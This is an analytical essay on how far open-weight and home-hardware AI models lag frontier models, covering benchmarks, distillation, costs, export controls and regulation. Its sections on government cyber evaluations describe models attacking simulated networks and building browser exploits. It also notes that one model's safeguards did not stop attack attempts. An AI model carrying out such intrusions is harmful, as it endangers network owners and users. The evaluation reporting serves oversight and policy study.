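Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, lists no newer study of home hardware. But a rough update is possible with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 for six models small enough to run on a gaming card. Each model's lag is counted from the release of the first frontier model that scored at least as high.

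| Home-size model | Released | Score | First frontier model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 6 months |
| Magistral Small | June 2025 | 134.2 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 9 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 | 15 months |
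| Qwen 3.6 35B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |

By this measure, the lag was about a year in 2026, probably longer than in 2025. But Epoch AI's 90% interval for Qwen 3.6's score runs from 142.1 to 148.1, which would put the model's lag anywhere from 8 to 16 months. The data also leave out Muse Glimmer and Alibaba's newer 27-billion-weight Qwen, either of which may have done better.

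Part of the increase comes from faster progress at the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models that don't reason at length, and has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024. Phi-4's three-month lag looks impressive mainly because the frontier had barely advanced for most of that year.

On 1 September, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best score in the index, 162.5. That is 17.5 points above Qwen 3.6, or about 15 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

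Buyers who can spend more on hardware trail the frontier by less time. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which runs on four Apple desktops that together cost about $38,000, scored 155.2. The frontier had passed that level in February with GPT-5.3 Codex, eight months before Meta published its model in October as Muse Spark Open. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, a level the frontier had passed in March, between four and five months before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. But the desktops K3 needs cost more than twice as much, and it would run slowly on them.

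### Open models of any size

A gaming card's lag comes partly from its small memory and partly from closed developers' lead over open ones. Studies that ignore hardware help to separate the two. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and looked for the latest date when the frontier was roughly level with it. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

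The four-month figure uses a generous definition of "level". Epoch AI recalculated each model's score many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. That rule is closer to the one in the table above, where Qwen 3.6 trails by 12 months. So perhaps half of a gaming card's lag comes from having to use a small model, and the other half from open models trailing closed ones on any hardware.

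Results for hacking are similar. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the subject, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

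AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seem to have narrowed the gap. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had few such networks. The comparison also does not cover the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index.

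The choice of test can double a single model's measured lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal project, estimates that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier had passed GLM-5.2's score seven months earlier, with Gemini 3 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), using its own tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Epoch AI's index gives nearly the same lag for that model.

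Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared results on public tests with those on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI gives the same problem as a reason its four-month estimate may be too short. The LessWrong post also notes that private tests could overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosts that promise not to keep the questions, and some of those hosts may run the model badly.

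A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much a model can do. On Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open models trailed by about seven months, which on that test could separate a useless assistant from a good one. But a model that trails can be dangerous. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

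### Where Kimi K3 stands

Moonshot's release of K3 on 16 July 2026 persuaded some people that the lag had almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in tests by Arena, which compares models, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, at 40% lower cost. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so by that ranking the lag was about five weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months.

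British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 and other models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result such flaws allow, which is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

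In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation has no defenders watching for intruders, so the attack is easier than it often would be on a real network.

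The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The public versions keep those safeguards, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a more capable closed model.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks K3 is at least four months behind overall and probably about six. He points out that Moonshot reported every benchmark at the model's maximum effort, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol do in similar tests. Epoch AI's index gives a lag of about four months, counting from K3's launch. K3 is nearly level with the best closed models at some popular tasks but much further behind at others, so five weeks is too short for a general estimate.

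### Better training, distillation and chips

Small models have improved a great deal with little increase in size. Google's Gemma gained 11.6 points on Epoch AI's index between the 27-billion-weight version of March 2025 and the 31-billion-weight version of April 2026, or about 11 points a year. An owner could get nearly all of that improvement by downloading the new model to the same graphics card. The frontier gained about 14 points a year over roughly the same period, so Gemma fell further behind.

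Some of this progress comes from distillation. The developer has a stronger "teacher" model answer a large number of questions, throws out the bad answers, and trains a "student" model to produce the remaining ones. These worked examples may be clearer and more relevant than most text on the web.

A developer who has the teacher's weights can go further and copy its probabilities. At each position in the text, the training program then tries to minimise

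L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is the probability the teacher gives to token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose the teacher gives "doctor" a 60% chance of coming next and "nurse" 30%. The student learns that both are reasonable and how they compare, whereas an ordinary sentence would show it only one of them. Someone who uses a closed model through its paid interface usually gets only the finished text, which contains less information per token.

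Training a small model on a larger model's answers can improve it a lot. Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch AI's data. DeepSeek trained a model of that family and size on the answers of its own, much larger R1, and it scored 62%. On the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen2.5 scored 26 and the DeepSeek-trained model scored 41. DeepSeek published the smaller model in the same week as R1, so owners of gaming cards could get part of R1's ability almost immediately.

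Distillation causes disputes when the teacher model belongs to a competitor. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a huge scale and train their own models on them. American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking, which weakens their moral complaint but doesn't excuse fraudulent accounts or settle how much distillation helped the Chinese models.

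Outsiders have only indirect evidence about whether K3 was distilled from other models. Mowshowitz judges it "somewhat distilled" and thinks Moonshot is closer to the frontier in the later stages of training than in pretraining. One would expect this pattern from distillation, since a teacher's answers are most useful in the later stages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at hacking. One possible reason is that closed models refuse many requests to write attacks, so their answers would contain few examples to learn from. But Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking, and the test results can't distinguish between these explanations.

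Distillation helps a trailing developer catch up, but the developer can't start training the student model until the teacher is available. It also can't transfer all of a large model's knowledge to a small one. A student with 30 billion weights may learn to reason in the teacher's style but still get more facts wrong, because it has less room to store them.

Better chips helped shorten the lag until 2025. The move from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised Epoch AI's limit on model size by about 40%. Since then, memory shortages have roughly halved the memory $9,500 buys in an Apple desktop, so hardware is currently doing little to shorten the lag.

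### Larger models and more computation per task

The largest open models are too big to fit on a gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's estimate of how many weights an RTX 5090 can hold implies that DeepSeek's model of December 2024 was about 17 times too large for the card, and that Kimi K3 is 70 times too large. As each generation of large open models grows, distillation and better training have to make up a larger difference in size before a home computer can run a model of similar ability.

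Models also do better on many tasks when they write more before answering. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the average output length of reasoning models was growing fivefold each year. An RTX 5090 that produces 64 tokens per second needs about five minutes for a 20,000-token answer. If that answer grew fivefold, to 100,000 tokens, the same card would take 26 minutes. A home computer could match last year's frontier model on an untimed test and still be too slow for the work people now give frontier models.

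Extra computation also allows more attempts at a problem. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and a program can check whether the answer works. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With a hundred, it is over 99%. A gaming card can run about eight attempts at once, and a company with a data centre can run thousands. The company gains even more if its agents can divide up a long job and check one another's work. Most lag studies don't measure this further gain because they compare models one at a time.

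Low prices partly make up for this, at least for people who rent open models. AISI estimated that one attempt on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so about 70 attempts with DeepSeek cost as much as one with Opus. But extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding, and DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far through the network as Opus 4.5.

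### Models that never leave the laboratory

All these studies compare open models with closed ones that the researchers could test. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons, so the true gap may be longer.

The best public evidence on this comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data and staff from mid-August to late October 2026, and METR published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three unreleased models. It finished training the first in July and the last in September or October, so it had held back at least one finished model for more than three months. If that model was more capable than everything on sale, home hardware trailed the most capable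 systems by some months more than the published lag.

METR also found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that estimate very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

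The estimate depends partly on the unreleased models. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 from benchmark scores after adding newer internal models. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

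METR warns that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers must largely trust METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings. But METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, and it could see much more than other outsiders can.

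If the most capable systems start improving faster, the measured lag might not change for some time. Suppose home models trail by 12 months, and the leading laboratory doubles its pace while home models improve at the old rate. The gap in ability starts growing immediately, but the lag stays at 12 months for the first year because home models are still reaching levels the laboratory passed before it sped up. The lag then grows by half a month every month, reaching 18 months two years after the change. A steady lag in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that home users are keeping up.

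Secrecy about methods may add to the delay. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, open developers must rediscover useful knowledge that they used to get from published research, or learn what they can from the finished models.

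Open developers may also stop publishing. If no new home-size model appeared, the lag would grow by a month every month. Owners could keep their existing models, and hobbyists would continue to fine-tune them, but those models would be unlikely to keep pace with the frontier for long. In autumn 2026 the trend was toward more publishing, as Meta and Amazon released large models. But the home-size models in the table come from only five companies, and none has promised to keep releasing them.

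### When this year's best model might run at home

Fable 5 came out in June 2026. If Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of a 6-to-12-month lag still holds, a gaming card should be able to run a model of similar ability between December 2026 and June 2027. This assumes that developers keep publishing good small models and that distillation works as well on newer skills, such as long agent tasks, as it did on exam questions. The April 2026 estimates of 12 and 15 months would move the date to between June and September 2027.

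Estimating from how fast models of one size improve gives a later date. If the best home-size model gains 11 points a year, as Gemma did, starting from Qwen 3.6's score of 145, it will reach Fable 5's 162.5 in about November 2027. This assumes that gaming cards get no more memory and that no home-size model since April has done better than the trend. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, it will by then be about 20 points above Fable 5.

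A model that fits on a gaming card is unlikely to equal the best one that fits in a data centre, because developers can use the same methods on both. In Epoch AI's 2025 study, home-size models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena while frontier models gained 80. At those rates, home-size models would have caught up in less than two years, but the 2026 scores on the Capabilities Index show no sign of that.

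Mowshowitz expects the frontier to move much faster. He writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts AI less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help. METR itself saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times. Forecasters have underestimated the pace before. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

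If the fast forecast is right, a household might still get Fable 5's ability on schedule in 2027, but the leading laboratories would be much further ahead by then. The forecast assumes that only those laboratories' research will speed up. Open developers' research might speed up too, because they can also use AI for it, including closed models they rent and open ones they run themselves. AISI doesn't predict whether the lag will grow or shrink, and says it can't tell from its 2026 results whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

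## Who gains access, and to what

A household with a gaming computer can choose between running Muse Glimmer at home and renting it from a host. It may also download Kimi K3, but will almost certainly have to rent it to use it, because few people can afford the machines needed to run it. Fable 5 can only be rented, whatever hardware the household owns.

According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, people who only rent K3 still benefit from its publication, because competition among hosts pushes its price towards the cost of computing.

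### Counting downloads and tokens

Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%, the Manhattan Institute reports. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because one company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while another's automated tests download the same small file every night.

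OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to the models they choose, counts tokens, which is closer to counting work done. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% at its peaks in 2025. By April 2026, models from Chinese developers accounted for more than 45% of weekly tokens. Rogin and Frankel later put the Chinese share close to 60% in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of American token requests in August went to open-weight models, but that figure includes models from all countries.

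Mozilla's estimate is much lower. It found that open models account for 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative. The estimates probably differ because they cover different customers. OpenRouter appeals to developers who want to switch models easily, often to save money. Its records leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps, and businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. If Mozilla's two figures are right, closed models earn six times as much per token as open ones.

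None of these figures covers models that people run themselves. A joint report of 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is "hard to track" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Uren notes that the committees warned that OpenRouter's data could "drastically understate" this use. The committees have a reason to stress how widely the models are used, because they want to restrict them, but they are right about the missing data.

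Nobody in this debate offers reliable figures for how model use divides between hosting companies, firms' own servers and home computers. A model on a disconnected laptop leaves no public trace, and people who run models for privacy are unlikely to volunteer their records. Hosting companies probably handle most use of trillion-weight models, since few people own machines that can hold one. The division for small models is much harder to guess. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) urge policymakers to base decisions on a detailed understanding of how people deploy these models, which the present figures don't provide.

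In the committees' case studies, Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Anysphere fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into its own coding model. Many people therefore use an open model through another company's product without choosing it or knowing which one it is.

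A developer who rents the strongest open model will usually be using a Chinese one, while someone with a gaming card has several good American ones to choose from. RedMonk observes that Chinese open models are generally large, with 70 billion weights or more, and that American ones such as Glimmer, Gemma and gpt-oss are smaller and easier to run locally. There are exceptions, including Alibaba's 27-billion-weight Qwen.

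### What a year costs

Suppose a light user asks 20 questions a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. A heavy user runs coding agents 250 days a year, with 10 million tokens of input and 500,000 of output on each of those days. The agents take in so much because they reread the same files and instructions at every step.

The table compares four ways of serving these users. It makes these assumptions:

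- A gaming computer costs $4,000, of which $2,500 is the graphics card at its 2025 price, and draws 700 watts while working.
- Four linked Mac Studios with 256 GB of memory each cost $38,000 and draw one kilowatt together.
- Both machines last four years and are then worth nothing. Electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- The heavy user keeps the gaming computer busy for three hours a day, or the slower Macs for six.
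- Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for its Large 4 model.
- A closed subscription costs the light user $20 a month and the heavy user $200, in line with what OpenAI and Anthropic charged in 2025.

| Option | Model | Light user, per year | Heavy user, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming computer at home | Muse Glimmer | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Four linked Macs at home | Mistral Large 4 | $9,500 | $9,800 |
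| Mistral's paid interface | Mistral Large 4 | $13 | $2,010 |
| Closed subscription | The developer's own models | $240 | $2,400 |

Running Large 4 at home costs the heavy user about five times as much as renting it, and the gap is far larger for the light user. The Macs would roughly break even with Mistral's prices only if agents kept them busy day and night for all four years. Many hosts also discount text that a model has recently processed, which would make renting cheaper still.

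A heavy user of Glimmer might save money by running it at home. Glimmer uses 30 billion weights per token and Large 4 uses 52 billion, so a host would probably charge less for Glimmer than Mistral does for Large 4. If the host charged more than about 55% of Mistral's price, the gaming computer would be cheaper. Someone who already owns a gaming computer pays only for electricity, about $2 a year for the light user and $95 for the heavy one.

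The subscription costs the light user more than renting Large 4, but it usually includes a stronger model and an app that needs no setup. The heavy user might reach the subscription's usage limits. Without a subscription, the same 125 million output tokens from Fable 5 would cost $6,250 at Anthropic's list price, plus input charges.

The calculation doesn't include the owner's time, and maintaining four linked computers could take a lot of it. The House committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but Uren points out that the committees didn't evaluate what it costs companies to run the models themselves.

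### Private data, work offline and a fixed version

Most people who buy a machine for a large model therefore need a reason other than saving money, and privacy is the most common one. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* explains that OpenAI could hand them over because they were on its servers. A court can also order people to produce files from their own computers, but then they know about the order and can contest it.

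Businesses also worry about revealing how they work. The Atlantic Council describes an essay in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that customers of closed models give the provider knowledge as well as money, because their prompts and corrections teach it about their business. A contract can limit what the provider keeps, but the customer still has to trust the provider and the laws it operates under. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* gives the example of the CLOUD Act, which may require a provider subject to US law to disclose data even if its server is in another country.

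A hosted open model has the same problem, so the user has to control the machine it runs on. That is becoming easier for models of moderate size. The Atlantic Council reports that more than thirty kinds of laptop with a new Nvidia chip were due to go on sale in autumn 2026, with up to 128 GB of memory and the ability to run models of about 120 billion weights.

A local model also works without an internet connection, which matters on a ship, in a rural clinic, or at a company that has had to disconnect its network during a cyberattack.

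The owner of a downloaded model decides when it changes. A company may test a closed model on hundreds of its own documents before relying on it to sort them. If the provider then updates the model, the company may have to repeat the tests, as Entrepreneur notes. Downloaded weights stay the same until their owner replaces them, although new software or different settings can still change the output. The disadvantage is that nobody else repairs the model, and it has no information about events after its training unless the owner adds a search tool or trains it further.

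Running a model locally doesn't protect users from what its developer has trained into the weights. The Manhattan Institute cites a CAISI evaluation in which DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, even when testers used downloaded copies in English. It also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws if the prompt mentioned a subject such as Tibet. There is no public evidence that any state has planted a backdoor in a Chinese model, but it would be very hard for a user to rule one out. Uren reports that DoorDash told the committees it treats its models' outputs as untrusted, which is sensible with a model from any country.

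### How people lose access to closed models

Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026 when the US government put export controls on it. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*, this was the first time the government had put export controls on a frontier model rather than on the chips that run it. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) explains that the government acted because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest models.

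The Hindustan Times opinion article *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe* defends officials' decision to act but criticises how they made it. The letter to Anthropic was private, and there was no published standard or appeal process. Customers therefore could not predict whether officials would do the same again, or to which company.

Lawfare describes three responses to the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Large models take far longer than a day or two to train, so the order can have affected little more than the timing and marketing. But developers did switch models, and GLM-5.2 overtook Anthropic on OpenRouter at a sixth of the price, according to the Hindustan Times article.

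A developer may also decide that the public shouldn't have a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. That decision may have delayed public access to comparable hacking ability only briefly. In its foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee cites an unnamed American frontier developer as reporting in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The unnamed developer competes with Z.ai, so its claim needs some caution.

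Other customers keep their accounts but can't use a closed model for certain tasks, as Hugging Face's investigators found. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) argues that such limits mainly bind the people who obey them, because attackers can use stolen accounts or foreign software while American defenders must go through procurement and audits. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and would benefit from looser rules. His argument also applies better to defenders with the staff and hardware to run an open model than to a small business, which may have no alternative when a closed model refuses.

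### Countries without large data centres

After the Fable order, governments outside the United States had to consider that Washington could cut off their access too. Saif Khan told a panel in June that there were many more calls for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on. He expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

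Publishing weights also suits Beijing because the countries that use them pay for the computers to run them. China doesn't have enough computing power to serve the world from its own data centres, according to IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*.

Some institutions can manage those costs. A large university or ministry could plausibly buy or rent the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3. Training a replacement for the model would be far harder. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A thousand chips would need about 19 months for such a run if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100.

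Training an older design is more realistic. DeepSeek's model of December 2024 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a little over three months on the same thousand chips. A country with those chips, good data and enough skilled people could therefore make a similar model, but would still depend on other countries' developers for anything near the current frontier.

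Buying the chips may require American permission. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for most exports of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The department fears that buyers there will pass the chips on. Under the rule, Rio de Janeiro could still download the next version of Qwen, but it might find it harder to get the machines needed to run the model.

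Lawfare compares China's open models to the telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia later needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some control of its network. In Lawfare's analysis, free weights give China a way into a country's technology, and they are useless without the rest of the technology. This is an overstatement for a model like Glimmer, which needs one gaming computer and free software. It is closer to the truth for K3, especially if a country also buys chips, cloud services and technical support from China.

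### If developers stop publishing

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the weights and core source code of the country's most advanced models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what this means for AI sovereignty in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights*. By ChinaTalk's account, the rule would cover any model that meets one of three tests:

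- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights. Four Chinese models do, including K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations, which may measure ability, safety, efficiency or even how much people use it.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which would apply to large or highly ranked models only if developers had trained them on "important data". Chinese regulators use that term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The difference could determine whether the rule affects a few models or most of the strongest ones. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the text was still a draft on 20 November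 and its scope was unsettled, though exporters already had to register.

The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times reports that it has also promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licensing. The rule wouldn't cover technology that is already public. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that some access through apps and paid interfaces would also stay outside the controls. A foreign customer might then be able to pay to use a new Chinese model but not download it, as with Fable 5.

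China looks unlikely to stop publishing open models for now. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to release basic models freely, review frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones at home. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop these releases without yet doing so. ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to release large models before the draft rule becomes final, so the draft may even speed up publication in the short term.

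Such a policy would hardly affect someone with a gaming card, whose models are a small fraction of the 2-trillion limit, unless a popular small model entered one of the top tens. Universities, start-ups and governments that run or rent the largest Chinese models would lose more. Shivam notes that Indian businesses already face uncertainty about future releases from DeepSeek and Alibaba. They could switch to Muse Spark Open, Amazon's Ergo or Mistral Large 4, but they would lose some quality and have to retest.

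But they couldn't be sure those models would have successors. The Manhattan Institute describes American open releases as voluntary one-offs that developers can't plan around. It proposes that Congress protect leading laboratories from antitrust penalties for cooperating on security if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule after independent risk tests. The House committees want a national programme with public computing power, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Neither idea would help a foreign ministry much if the United States later restricted exports of the weights as well.

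Buyers' own governments can also block access. The US government has banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and the committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models and to federal contractors, Mint reports. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

If American and Chinese developers both stopped releasing open weights, the copies people already have would keep working. People who rent access to a hosted model would be less secure, because hosts have little reason to keep serving an old model once most customers have left. Anyone without the hardware to run the model could then lose the use of it, even if the weights were still legal to download. A university or government that wants to be sure of keeping a particular model therefore needs its own copy of the weights and a machine that can run them.

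## Where oversight can act once weights are public

A university with its own copy of a model and a machine to run it doesn't need anyone's permission to use it, so authorities can't easily see or stop that use. But governments can regulate the companies that make the chips, the developer that trains and publishes the model, the website that distributes the file, and the hosting company that often runs it. Some of those rules stop being effective once the weights are public, and people who run the model on a home computer avoid most of the others.

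### Chips

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies design these chips, so they are easier to count than software. The United States bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the export controls covered shipping chips, not using them over the internet.

The chip rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Besides requiring licences for five countries, it makes overseas data centres identify their end users if they serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies because the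 Commerce Department thinks they pose less of a threat. That distinction may be hard to enforce, since Alibaba is an online retailer and also trains Qwen.

Enforcement has been slow. In 2024 the department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but Nvidia did not stop selling to it until June 2025. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, so gaps in enforcement may have helped Moonshot develop Kimi K3.

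Chip controls can delay the next model and limit how many copies of a published one a country can run. They have little effect on a person who wants to run one copy of a small model, because shops sell gaming graphics cards without asking what the buyer will do with them.

### Large training runs

Lawmakers often use the number of operations in a training run to decide which models need attention. A developer can estimate this number before training starts. A large run is also difficult to hide because it needs a data centre, contracts and a lot of electricity.

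The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives developers of general-purpose models on the European market four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, change and distribute the model. European Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude licences that ban commercial use or restrict it above a certain number of users. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence should qualify, but the company licence on Muse Spark Open probably doesn't.

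The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Under the Act's timetable, from August 2026 the Commission could fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

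A separate exemption covers complete AI systems released under open licences, such as a chatbot with its software. It doesn't apply to high-risk systems, to practices the Act bans, or to the Act's transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

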